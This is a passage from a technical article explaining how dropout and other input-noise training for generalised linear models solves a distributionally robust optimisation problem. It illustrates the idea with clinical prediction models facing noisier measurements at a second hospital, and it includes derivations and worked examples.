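# Noise injection into input features as distributionally robust learning

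## Input noise, shifted populations and the min-max problem

Noise injection means training a predictive model on randomly perturbed input features while leaving the outcomes unchanged. Practitioners mostly use it to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training sample better than it fits other data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a body of theory, with roots in statistics, operations research and control, for finding decisions that hold up when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. The two have separate histories, but in some models they lead to exactly the same predictor. In those cases, the noise protects against a specific family of changes in the population, and one can ask which changes that family includes.

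Suppose, for example, that a hospital fits a model that predicts a complication from blood pressure, using the average of several readings per patient taken under standard conditions. A second hospital adopts the model, but its staff take a single reading with whatever device is free. Even if the patients at the two hospitals are alike, the second hospital's readings will vary more. Such differences are common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists among their sources assay kits and scanners from different manufacturers, and the method and timing of blood pressure measurements.

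Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated the harm from this extra scatter in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They generated outcomes from a logistic regression on one predictor, fitted a model to 2,000 patients whose predictor carried some random error, and tested it on 2,000 others, repeating each scenario 10,000 times. In the scenarios where only the precision fell between fitting and testing, the c-statistic dropped from 0.745 to 0.655. (The c-statistic is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not; 0.5 is guessing.) The median calibration slope was 0.38, where 1 is correct and anything lower means that the predicted risks are too extreme. The predictions were too extreme because the fitted coefficient suits readings whose spread is largely real, and in the noisier setting more of the spread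 is instrument error. A single predictor was the worst case in these simulations, and models with a second, consistently measured predictor were less affected.

In the same simulations, the calibration slope was 1.00 when measurements were equally noisy at fitting and at testing, so the miscalibration came from the mismatch in noise, not from the measurement error itself. This suggests a remedy for when nobody can improve the second hospital's instruments: the first hospital can add noise to its own training data. But adding noise can also harm calibration. When Luijken and colleagues fitted the model on noisy readings and tested it on precise ones, it ranked patients better, but the calibration slope rose to 3.11, which means the predicted risks were far too close to the average.

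### The two training problems

Write $X$ for the covariates, the $d$ input features from which a model predicts, and $Y$ for the outcome. The model has parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell(X,Y,\theta)$ measures how badly its prediction misses, for instance by the squared error or by the negative log-likelihood. Given training data $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, ordinary training picks the $\theta$ with the smallest average training loss,

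$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i,\theta),$$

a procedure that machine learning calls empirical risk minimisation. Noise injection replaces each $x_i$ by a perturbed copy $\tilde{x}_i$. With additive noise the copy is $x_i+\xi_i$; with multiplicative noise each covariate in $x_i$ gets its own random factor from $\xi_i$. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\xi_i}\big[\ell(\tilde{x}_i,y_i,\theta)\big].$$

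The objective now has two averages, an outer one over patients and an inner one over the noise, whose distribution the modeller fixed before training. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, write the objective in this form for dropout noise, which deletes covariates at random and scales up those that remain. Computing the inner average exactly for dropout noise takes $2^d$ evaluations of the loss for each patient, because each of the $d$ covariates has two possible states. In practice one usually draws a patient and a perturbation, takes a small gradient step and repeats.

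DRO starts from a different worry. The average training loss stands in for the expected loss in the population where the model will be used, and that population may have another distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and the variance of demand. In the notation used here the problem is

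$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ of candidate distributions is called the ambiguity set. Modellers often build it around a reference distribution, usually that of the training sample, which gives each of the $n$ observed patients weight $1/n$. The supremum is a given model's highest expected loss over the set, or the level that the losses approach if no distribution in the set attains it. A distribution that attains it is a worst-case distribution for that model.

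Solving this problem guarantees that if the second hospital's distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, the model's expected loss there cannot exceed the minimised worst-case value. No other model has a smaller bound of this kind. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make this point for their own choice of set. They also note that when the actual shift is milder than the worst one, the formulation does not guarantee a lower loss than ordinary training. The guarantee requires no data from the second hospital. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* separates methods that use data from a target population, and so suit that population, from methods aimed at a range of possible populations. DRO in the form above belongs to the second group, as does noise injection when the modeller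 chooses the noise without using data from the target population.

The min-max problem is usually described as a game between a statistician, who picks $\theta$ to minimise the expected loss, and nature, which picks $\mathbb{Q}$ from $\mathcal{U}$ to maximise it. Nature is only a device for reasoning about ignorance. In Blanchet and colleagues' version, the players choose simultaneously, and nature corrupts the covariates with noise. The statistician knows the distribution of that noise but never sees the individual draws, which is nearly the same position as that of a modeller who trains on perturbed data. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a pair $(\theta^{*},\mathbb{Q}^{*})$ from which neither player gains by moving alone. Reversing the order of the minimum and maximum gives the problem of finding the least favourable distribution, the one whose lowest achievable expected loss is highest.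 The value of the reversed problem never exceeds that of the original, and when the two values are equal, the order of play does not matter.

### How to build the ambiguity set

The guarantee depends on the choice of $\mathcal{U}$, which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, call central to the framework. Researchers have chosen this set in several quite different ways.

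The oldest way to define the set of distributions is to fix their moments and support. The set contains every distribution on a given range of values with, for example, a given mean and covariance. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes some that ample historical data would rule out. If one fixes only the support, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the most damaging data point, and DRO reduces to classical robust optimisation, which does not use probabilities.

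A second construction takes all distributions within some radius of the reference distribution, measured by a divergence such as Kullback–Leibler, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same events. In the form that Duchi and Namkoong use, a distribution in the set can put weight only where the reference distribution does. If the reference is a training sample, the worst-case distribution can therefore only reweight the patients already observed, giving more weight to those with high losses. This can represent a hospital that sees more of the difficult cases, but not one with a worse blood pressure monitor, because the monitor produces combinations of reading and outcome that no patient in the sample had.

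Transport distances remove this restriction. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average cost of moving probability mass to turn one into the other, so a Wasserstein ball includes distributions in which the data points themselves have moved. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge the appeal of such sets but note that the problem is computationally tractable only under restrictive conditions. Someone must also choose the ball's radius, whether the ball is defined by a divergence or a transport distance. Wang and Wang (2022) note in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that a ball that is too small may miss the true distribution, while one that is too large gives a bound too loose to be useful. Shen and colleagues add that if real populations differ from the training population in one particular direction, a ball large enough to reach them also includes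 many distributions in other directions that nobody expects to meet, which makes the resulting predictions overly cautious.

The remaining option is to specify a noise model. Blanchet and colleagues start from the reference distribution and multiply the covariates by random factors independent of $X$ and $Y$, leaving the outcomes unchanged. The factors may have any distribution within stated limits, and the ambiguity set contains every distribution of the data that results. This construction fits the two hospitals best and is the one that noise injection resembles. But the set is narrow, and it generally excludes the distribution at a hospital with the same instruments and older patients.

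### When the average is already the worst case

Any claim that noise injection solves a DRO problem is puzzling, because noise injection averages over one fixed noise distribution, while DRO guards against the worst of many distributions. The literature on perturbed inputs ordinarily treats averaging and worst-case training as opposites. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) describes average-case training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative, and proposes a method that lies between them.

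The answer turns on what nature is choosing. In the noise model nature selects a distribution of perturbations and does not get to pick the perturbation of each patient separately. The worst case is thus itself an average over random draws. Suppose now that some noise distribution in the set gives a joint distribution $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$ with

$$\sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}\big[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\big]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

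Then the supremum drops out of the DRO problem, leaving the noise-injected objective with $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$ as the noise. The two problems have the same solutions because they minimise the same function.

This condition is strong. Wang and Wang observe that, under mild conditions, a min-max problem always has the same optimal value as ordinary minimisation under some single distribution, but finding that distribution generally requires solving the min-max problem. Here the modeller knows the distribution before training starts, and it does not depend on $\theta$.

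Such a distribution may not exist. For example, the second hospital's monitor might read either one unit high for everybody or one unit low for everybody, with the ambiguity set consisting of these two populations and their mixtures. If a linear model with a positive coefficient makes predictions that are too high on average, its squared loss is larger when the monitor reads high. If its predictions are too low on average, the loss is larger when the monitor reads low, so no distribution in the set is worst for every model.

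Even so, the noise-trained model can be the robust one. Train a linear model with an intercept on data in which half the readings are one unit high and half one unit low. The fitted model's errors average to zero on the original readings, so both monitors hurt it equally and the half-and-half mixture is as bad for it as anything else in the set. Call the fitted model $\theta^{*}$ and the mixture $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$. For any rival $\theta$,

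$$\sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\ell(X,Y,\theta^{*})]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}[\ell(X,Y,\theta^{*})]\le\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}[\ell(X,Y,\theta)]\le\sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\ell(X,Y,\theta)],$$

and $\theta^{*}$ therefore solves the min-max problem. It is enough, in other words, that the noise be worst for the model that comes out of training. The stronger condition is still the more useful one to have. It makes the noise-injected loss an upper bound for every model, including one whose training stopped early, and one can check it without training anything. It holds for dropout noise in generalised linear models (those that predict through one weighted sum of the covariates) and, with additive noise, in linear regression, where the noise amounts to a ridge penalty on the size of the coefficients.

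### Which shift, and on what evidence

Covariate shift changes the distribution of $X$ but not the distribution of $Y$ given $X$, a definition that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira. In measurement-error shift, the covariates are recorded with more error while the outcomes stay the same. This also changes the relationship between the recorded covariates and the outcomes. For example, a recorded pressure of 160 from a poor monitor is weaker evidence of high pressure than the same reading from a good one, so the risk given the recorded value changes. Protection against noisier instruments therefore does not guarantee protection against a different mix of patients.

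A proof that a noise-trained model is optimal over a stated ambiguity set, for a given model class and loss, does not show that the second hospital's distribution lies in that set. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing the covariates of a finite sample will not in general reproduce even the population the sample came from. A guarantee over perturbed samples is therefore not by itself a guarantee about future patients.

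Simulations let the researcher decide what changes between fitting and testing. In their large-sample illustrations, Luijken and colleagues kept the population the same and varied only the measurements, so they could attribute the loss of calibration to the measurements. The drawback is that the instrument errors were Gaussian because the researchers chose that distribution.

Data from real hospitals contain genuine population shifts, but other differences usually accompany them. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* reports a surgical prediction model that lost accuracy when its developers tested it on patients from elsewhere. The two groups of patients differed in their mix of procedures, the surgical approach and the processing of their blood pressure records. The study could not determine how much of the loss each difference caused, or rule out that the model was misspecified.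 Tests on such data can show whether a noise-trained model does better in a new place, but they will rarely show that the noise helped for the reason the theorem gives.

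## Multiplicative noise: random deletion of features is the worst case

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed dropout in 2012 as a way of training neural networks. In a model that predicts directly from the covariates, dropout is multiplicative noise: it sets each covariate to 0 with probability $\delta$ and otherwise divides it by $1-\delta$, which keeps its average unchanged. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for generalised linear models, this noise is the worst member of a family of measurement errors, whatever the model's coefficients (Theorem 1 in the 2023 journal version of their paper, Theorem 2 in the preprint). This worst case does not resemble the errors of a real instrument such as the second hospital's blood pressure monitor. With $\delta = 0.2$, the monitor would read zero for a fifth of the patients and 25% high for the rest.

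### The family of errors

A generalised linear model gives the outcome the conditional density

$$f(Y\mid X,\theta)=h(Y,\phi)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Y\,\beta^{\top}X-\Psi(\beta^{\top}X)}{a(\phi)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ holds the coefficients, $\phi$ is a scale parameter and $a(\phi)$ is positive. The function $\Psi$, the log-partition function, makes the density integrate to one. With $\Psi(u)=u^2/2$ the model is linear regression with Gaussian errors, and with $\Psi(u)=\log(1+e^u)$ it is logistic regression. Poisson regression also has this form. The loss is the negative log-likelihood,

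$$\ell(X,Y,\theta)=-\ln h(Y,\phi)+\frac{\Psi(\beta^{\top}X)-Y\,\beta^{\top}X}{a(\phi)},$$

so the covariates affect it only through the weighted sum $\beta^{\top}X$.

Nature multiplies each covariate $X_j$ by a random factor $\xi_j$. The factors $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_d$ are independent of the data and of each other. Nature may give each factor any distribution on $[0, 1/(1-\delta)]$ with mean 1. When $\delta=0.2$, a recorded value can be anywhere from 0 to 125% of the original. Because each factor has mean 1, recorded values are right on average. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}(\mathbb{Q}_0,\delta)$ contains every distribution that such factors can produce from the reference distribution $\mathbb{Q}_0$.

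Multiplicative noise is a suitable model for quantities whose measurement error grows with their size. Blanchet and colleagues mention studies of exposure to toxic chemicals, and public datasets in which the US Census Bureau has masked business figures with multiplicative noise to protect confidentiality.

Write $X\odot\xi$ for the covariates after each has received its factor, and $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$ for the distribution in which all the factors are dropout noise. The theorem is that, for every $\theta$,

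$$\sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}(\mathbb{Q}_0,\delta)}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}\big[\ell(X\odot\xi,Y,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}\big[\ell(X\odot\xi,Y,\theta)\big].$$

If the reference distribution $\mathbb{Q}_0$ is the training sample, the right-hand side is the objective that dropout training minimises. The only assumption about $\mathbb{Q}_0$ is that the expected losses are finite, which is always true for a sample. The data therefore need not follow the generalised linear model.

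### Why the endpoints are worst

For one patient with covariates $x$ and outcome $y$, and with the coefficients held fixed, the loss is $A(u)=(\Psi(u)-yu)/a(\phi)$ plus a constant, where $u=\sum_j\beta_jx_j\xi_j$. $A$ is convex because $\Psi$ is convex and $yu$ is linear in $u$.

Suppose first that only one factor is random. Call it $\xi$, let $f(\xi)$ be the loss as a function of it, and let $b=1/(1-\delta)$ be the top of its range. On an interval, a convex function lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, so

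$$f(\xi)\le\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{b}\Big)f(0)+\frac{\xi}{b}\,f(b).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\xi$, so its expectation depends only on the mean of $\xi$, which is 1. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(\xi)]\le\Big(1-\frac1b\Big)f(0)+\frac1b f(b)=\delta f(0)+(1-\delta)\,f\!\Big(\frac{1}{1-\delta}\Big).$$

This last expression is the expected loss under dropout noise, which belongs to the family, so dropout noise attains the bound. The result is the Edmundson–Madansky inequality. *Revisiting Gruss's inequality* (2010) credits the one-variable version to Edmundson and the extension to Madansky, who published the version for several variables in *Bounds on the Expectation of a Convex Function* (1959).

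When all but one of the $d$ random factors are fixed at arbitrary values, the loss is still convex in the remaining factor, so giving that factor the dropout distribution cannot lower the expected loss. This is true for every setting of the other factors, and therefore also on average over them. Replacing the distributions one at a time gives every factor dropout noise without lowering the expected loss at any step. This argument requires independent factors, because changing the distribution of one must leave the distribution of the others unchanged. *Solving SLP Recourse Problems with Arbitrary Multivariate Distributions* likewise describes the classic inequality for several variables as valid only in the independent case. Averaging over patients completes the proof.

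The probabilities $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ depend only on the range and the mean, not on the outcome or the coefficients, so the same noise distribution is worst for every patient and every model. Convexity makes this possible. Hoeffding (1955), in *The Extrema of the Expected Value of a Function*, showed that for independent variables with given ranges and $k$ moment conditions each, one need only consider variables taking at most $k+1$ values. Here the mean is the only condition, so two values are enough. For a general function, the two values that maximize the expectation could lie anywhere in the range and could change with the function, but convexity places them at the ends.

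Many DRO problems lack this property. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of Scarf's bound, where the loss is zero up to a threshold $a$ and rises linearly beyond it, and the set contains all distributions with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The worst case again has two points, but their positions, $a\pm\sqrt{a^2+\sigma^2}$, depend on the threshold. In the newsvendor problem, the threshold depends on how much stock the vendor orders, so each order quantity has its own worst case and no fixed distribution can replace the set. The same survey describes a result similar to the one for dropout. If the range, mean and mean absolute deviation of each independent component are fixed, the worst case for every convex loss puts each component's mass on three points, the two ends of the range and the mean.

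The inequality holds for each patient before any averaging, so it also covers errors whose distribution varies from patient to patient. For example, a monitor may be less precise when the heartbeat is irregular. The factors need only have mean 1 and be independent of one another given the patient's covariates and outcome. These conditions allow a larger set of distributions than the theorem does, and Blanchet and colleagues point out that their set is not the largest for which dropout is optimal.

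Deletion is the worst case because the range of the noise extends down to zero. If measurement errors never exceed 20% in either direction, the same argument on the interval $[0.8,1.2]$ gives a worst case that puts half the weight on each end and deletes nothing. More generally, any two-valued noise with mean 1 is the worst case over the errors that lie between its two values. The modeller therefore still has to choose the range of the noise, though not its form, and can use knowledge of the instruments to do so.

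### When the loss is not convex

Requiring convexity does not restrict the model under the log-likelihood loss, since the log-partition function of any generalised linear model with an open parameter space is convex. It is a real restriction under other losses. Blanchet and colleagues prove a converse. Under some smoothness conditions, if dropout noise is the worst case for all coefficients, all numbers of covariates and all reference distributions, then the loss must be convex in the weighted sum. Under squared error, a model that predicts $g(\beta^{\top}x)$ meets this condition only if $g$ is linear.

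The theorem therefore does not cover logistic regression scored by the Brier score, the squared difference between outcome and predicted risk. Suppose a patient develops the complication although the model's weighted sum, all of it from one covariate, is $-4$, which gives a predicted risk of 1.8%. The squared error is 0.964. Dropout noise with $\delta=0.2$ makes the sum 0 with probability 0.2 and $-5$ otherwise, which lowers the expected squared error to 0.839 because the noise sometimes deletes the misleading covariate value. The same noise raises the patient's expected log-likelihood loss from 4.02 to 4.14.

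### A worked example

Take squared loss and a single patient with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and let the coefficient be 2. The model predicts 2 and the loss is 1. Under dropout noise with $\delta=0.2$, the prediction is 0 with probability 0.2, for a loss of 1, and $2\times1.25=2.5$ with probability 0.8, for a loss of 2.25. The expected loss is

$$0.2\times1+0.8\times2.25=2.$$

Uniform noise on $[0.75,1.25]$ also belongs to the family. Its variance is $0.5^2/12\approx0.021$ and the coefficient is 2, so the expected loss is $1+4\times0.021\approx1.08$. For dropout, the chord gives the same expected loss as the direct calculation. The loss as a function of the factor $\xi$ is $(2\xi-1)^2$, which equals 1 at $\xi=0$ and 2.25 at $\xi=1.25$, and the line through those points has height 2 at $\xi=1$.

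Deleting a reading here leaves the loss at 1, the same as without noise. All the extra loss comes from the surviving readings, which must be 25% too high for the factor to average to 1.

### Equilibrium and the least favourable noise

Suppose the dropout objective has a minimiser $\theta^{*}$. Then $(\theta^{*},\mathbb{Q}^{*})$ is a Nash equilibrium of the game between the statistician and nature. Nature cannot gain by moving away from $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$, because $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$ is the worst case for every $\theta$, and the statistician cannot gain by moving away from $\theta^{*}$, because $\theta^{*}$ is by construction a best response to $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$.

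That dropout noise is also least favourable follows from a chain that begins and ends with the same quantity:

$$\inf_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}[\ell]\ \le\ \sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\inf_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\ell]\ \le\ \inf_{\theta}\sup_{\mathbb{Q}\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}}[\ell]\ =\ \inf_{\theta}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}^{*}}[\ell].$$

The first inequality holds because $\mathbb{Q}^{*}$ is one member of the set, the second holds in any such game, and the final equality is the theorem, so all four quantities are equal. No noise in the family makes the smallest achievable loss higher than dropout noise does, and the order of play doesn't matter. The guarantee still holds if the second hospital acquires its instruments after the model is published, even if somebody chooses them to exploit the model's weaknesses.

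### The penalty in linear regression

For squared loss one can carry out the average over the noise by hand. The factors have mean 1, so the perturbed prediction still averages to $\beta^{\top}x$, and the expected squared error is the original squared error plus the variance of the prediction. Independence removes the covariances between factors, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y-\sum_j\beta_jx_j\xi_j\Big)^2\Big]=(y-\beta^{\top}x)^2+\sum_j\beta_j^2x_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi_j).$$

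For dropout noise, $\mathbb{E}[\xi_j^2]=(1-\delta)/(1-\delta)^2=1/(1-\delta)$, and subtracting the squared mean gives a variance of $\delta/(1-\delta)$. Averaged over the training sample, the objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\beta^{\top}x_i)^2+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_{j=1}^d\beta_j^2m_j,\qquad m_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nx_{ij}^2.$$

This is a ridge penalty in which each squared coefficient carries the second moment of its own covariate as a weight. If $\mathbf{X}$ is the matrix whose rows are the patients' covariates and $\mathbf{y}$ the vector of outcomes, the minimiser is

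$$\hat\beta(\delta)=\Big(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X})\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ keeps the diagonal entries and sets the rest to zero. Ordinary ridge regression has the identity matrix in that place.

For squared loss, there is also a shorter proof that dropout is the worst case. A factor $\xi$ between 0 and $b$ satisfies $\xi^2\le b\xi$, so if its mean is 1, its variance is at most $b-1=\delta/(1-\delta)$, the variance of dropout noise. Allowing too wide a range makes the penalty larger than necessary. The worst error on $[0.8,1.2]$ has variance 0.04, but the smallest dropout family that contains all such errors has $\delta=1/6$ and a penalty weight of 0.2, which is five times as large.

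Because of the weights, the penalty does not depend on a variable's units. Recording body weight in pounds instead of kilograms multiplies $m_j$ and divides $\beta_j^2$ by the same amount. The penalty does depend on where zero lies, because $m_j$ is the average square of the raw values, not their variance. Systolic pressure with mean 130 and standard deviation 20 has a second moment of 17,300 and a variance of 400, so leaving it uncentred makes the penalty on its coefficient 43 times as heavy. Centring also changes the assumed error, because the noise then multiplies a patient's distance from the average pressure, and a deletion records the patient as average. To protect against monitors whose error is proportional to the pressure itself, a modeller should apply the noise to the raw reading. The intercept can be kept free of noise, since the theorem allows a different $\delta_j$ for each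 covariate, including zero.

How much the coefficients shrink depends on whether covariates duplicate one another. If a single centred covariate has an ordinary least-squares coefficient $b_0$, dropout training gives $(1-\delta)b_0$, which is $0.8b_0$ when $\delta=0.2$. If the model instead contains $k$ copies of that covariate, the penalty is smallest when they share the coefficient equally, and the total coefficient becomes $b_0/(1+\delta/(k(1-\delta)))$. Two copies give $0.89b_0$ and ten give $0.98b_0$. The total shrinks less with ten copies because the errors from deletion are independent across copies and largely cancel.

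### Earlier readings of dropout

Researchers had explained dropout in other ways before anyone connected it with DRO. Hinton and colleagues motivated it as a form of model averaging, in which each random deletion leaves a smaller model and training on many deletions combines them. Later researchers looked for the penalty that deletion implies. *To Drop or Not to Drop* (2015) surveys that literature and reports a common conclusion that dropout acts as a regulariser, which is ridge-type when the underlying problem is convex.

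In generalised linear models other than linear regression, the penalty is no longer exactly quadratic. Since the noise leaves the mean of the weighted sum unchanged, the term containing the outcome cancels, and the amount that dropout adds to the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{n\,a(\phi)}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\beta^{\top}(x_i\odot\xi_i))\big]-\Psi(\beta^{\top}x_i)\Big)\ \approx\ \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}\sum_{j=1}^d\beta_j^2\;\frac{1}{n\,a(\phi)}\sum_{i=1}^n\Psi''(\beta^{\top}x_i)\,x_{ij}^2,$$

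where the approximation is a second-order expansion in the noise. In the logistic example above, the noise added 0.126 to the patient's log-likelihood loss, and it would have added the same amount had the complication not occurred. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) exploits this by estimating the penalty from patients whose outcomes are unknown.

That paper shows that dropout is equivalent, to first order, to a ridge penalty applied after rescaling the covariates by an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine each coefficient. In logistic regression $\Psi''$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted risk, so patients with predicted risk near 0 or 1 contribute little to the penalty. A covariate that is zero for most patients and gives confident predictions for the rest is therefore penalised lightly, which is why the paper describes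 dropout as favouring rare but useful features.

The minimax theorem is consistent with these accounts. The penalty describes dropout's effect on the coefficients, while the theorem identifies a set of populations for which a penalty of exactly this form and strength is optimal. The theorem is also exact at any noise level, whereas the ridge form is an approximation outside linear regression.

### How far the out-of-sample bound reaches

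Let $\hat\theta(\delta)$ be the dropout-trained model, and let $\tilde{\mathbb{Q}}$ be any distribution that arises when noise from the family perturbs the covariates in the training sample. Blanchet and colleagues obtain as a corollary

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\mathbb{Q}}}\big[\ell(X,Y,\hat\theta(\delta))\big]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(x_i\odot\xi_i,y_i,\hat\theta(\delta))\big].$$

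The right-hand side is the minimised training objective. The inequality is not a large-sample approximation and holds for any $n$.

Dropout training with $\delta=0.2$ on only the patient with $x=y=1$ gives a coefficient of 0.8 and a minimised objective of $0.2^2+0.25\times0.8^2=0.20$. Ordinary training gives a coefficient of 1, which fits this data point perfectly. The table compares the two models' expected squared losses under several conditions at the second hospital.

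| Readings at the second hospital | In the family? | Dropout-trained (0.8) | Ordinary (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | 0.040 | 0 |
| Uniform error between −25% and +25% | yes | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Dropout noise, $\delta=0.2$ | yes | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 20% recorded as zero, the rest exact | no | 0.232 | 0.200 |
| Never taken, always recorded as zero | no | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The bound of 0.20 holds in the first three rows, as it must, but under mild errors the dropout-trained model does worse than the ordinary one. It does better only if the variance of the factor exceeds $\delta/(2-\delta)$, which is 0.11 here. The largest variance in the family is 0.25. The same threshold applies to any linear regression on one centred covariate.

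The bound fails in the last two rows. When a fifth of patients have missing readings recorded as zeros, the noise resembles dropout, except that the surviving readings have not been scaled up, so the factor has mean 0.8 and lies outside the family. Dividing the second hospital's surviving readings by 0.8 or, equivalently, dividing the dropout-trained coefficients by 0.8 before use makes the noise dropout noise again and returns the loss to 0.20. Rescaling cannot help with a covariate that the second hospital never measures. A steady bias is also outside the family. In the earlier example with a coefficient of 2, a monitor that reads 25% high for everyone gives a loss of 2.25, above the worst case of 2.

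Even if the second hospital's errors are of the right kind, its data can fall outside the family, because every distribution in the family is a perturbation of the training sample. Perturbation leaves the outcomes and their proportions unchanged. The noise factor can shrink or stretch a value but cannot change its sign, and a zero stays zero. If diabetes is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, the noise can erase a diagnosis but cannot add a false one. For the same reasons, the true population generally lies outside the set, whatever the choice of $\delta$. The theorem would apply with the true population as the reference distribution, but then nobody could compute the bound. Blanchet and colleagues handle ordinary sampling error with a separate large-sample result, in which $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

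If $\delta$ stays fixed while the sample grows, then under mild conditions the coefficients converge to the minimiser of the population dropout loss, which generally differs from the limit of ordinary maximum likelihood. In linear regression this limit has the same scaled ridge form as before, with population moments in place of sample ones. When the covariates have zero cross-moments, the limit is $1-\delta$ times the best linear coefficients. With centred covariates, $\delta=0.2$ and exact readings, the calibration slope would then be 1.25 however many patients the first hospital enrolled. The predictions stay too close to the average, a milder form of the error that Luijken and colleagues found when they fitted on noisy readings and tested on precise ones. The estimator is therefore inconsistent, which is a defect if the aim is to learn how the outcome depends on accurately measured covariates.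 But the shrunken coefficients are right for predicting from readings that do carry the worst-case error, for which the maximum-likelihood coefficients are too large.

### Covariates that fail together

Assuming that the factors are independent excludes a common kind of failure, in which one fault corrupts many features at once. For example, if one analyser supplies a dozen blood values and is badly calibrated, all of them are wrong.

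Suppose two covariates each contribute 1 to the prediction, so $\beta_1x_1=\beta_2x_2=1$. With $\delta=0.2$, each factor has variance 0.25. If the deletions are independent, the variances add and the expected squared loss rises by 0.5. If the two covariates are always deleted together, they share one factor, which multiplies their total contribution of 2. The expected loss then rises by $2^2\times0.25=1.0$, twice as much, although the distribution of each covariate on its own is the same in both cases.

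Making joint deletion the new worst case fixes the theorem only if the contributions have the same sign, as the following increases in expected squared loss show.

| Pattern of deletion, $\delta=0.2$ for each covariate | Contributions 1 and 1 | Contributions 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always together | 1.000 | 0 |
| Never together | 0.375 | 0.625 |

When the contributions have opposite signs, joint deletion is harmless because the two errors cancel, and the most damaging pattern deletes one covariate at a time. The worst case then depends on the signs of the coefficients, which are unknown until the model is fitted, so the min-max problem no longer reduces to training on a fixed noise distribution.

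In an appendix, Blanchet and colleagues consider this extension, keeping the range and mean of each factor but allowing any dependence between them. For squared loss, the worst noise then deletes blocks of covariates at once, which they call block dropout. Finding the blocks requires solving a linear programme with infinitely many constraints for each candidate $\beta$, and they expect the computation to be heavy. The answer is known in one special case. *High dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2022) restates the known result that when 0-or-1 variables have the same probability of being 1 and may depend on each other in any way, the expected value of any convex function of their sum is largest if they are all 0 or all 1 together. Deleting all covariates at once is therefore the worst case for both logistic and squared loss when the covariates make equal contributions of the same sign.

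The difference between joint and independent deletion grows with the number of covariates. If $d$ equal contributions add up to $T$, independent deletion adds $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,T^2/d$ to the squared loss and joint deletion adds $\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,T^2$, so with ten covariates the independent model understates the added loss tenfold. Ignoring dependence does not always cause such a large error. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2009), in *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization*, define the correlation gap as the ratio of the expected cost under the worst joint distribution of yes-or-no variables to the expected cost under independence. They identify classes of cost for which the gap stays well bounded, including submodular costs, where an item adds less to a larger collection than to a smaller one. Squared loss with contributions of the same sign has the opposite property, because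 each further contribution adds more the larger the sum already is.

A modeller who knows in advance which covariates share a device can keep the theorem by giving each device one factor. The weighted sum is then $\sum_g\xi_g\sum_{j\in g}\beta_jx_j$, where $g$ runs over the devices, and the loss is still convex in each $\xi_g$. The exchange argument goes through unchanged, and deleting whole groups independently of one another is the worst case for every $\beta$. In linear regression the penalty becomes

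$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_g\Big(\sum_{j\in g}\beta_jx_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

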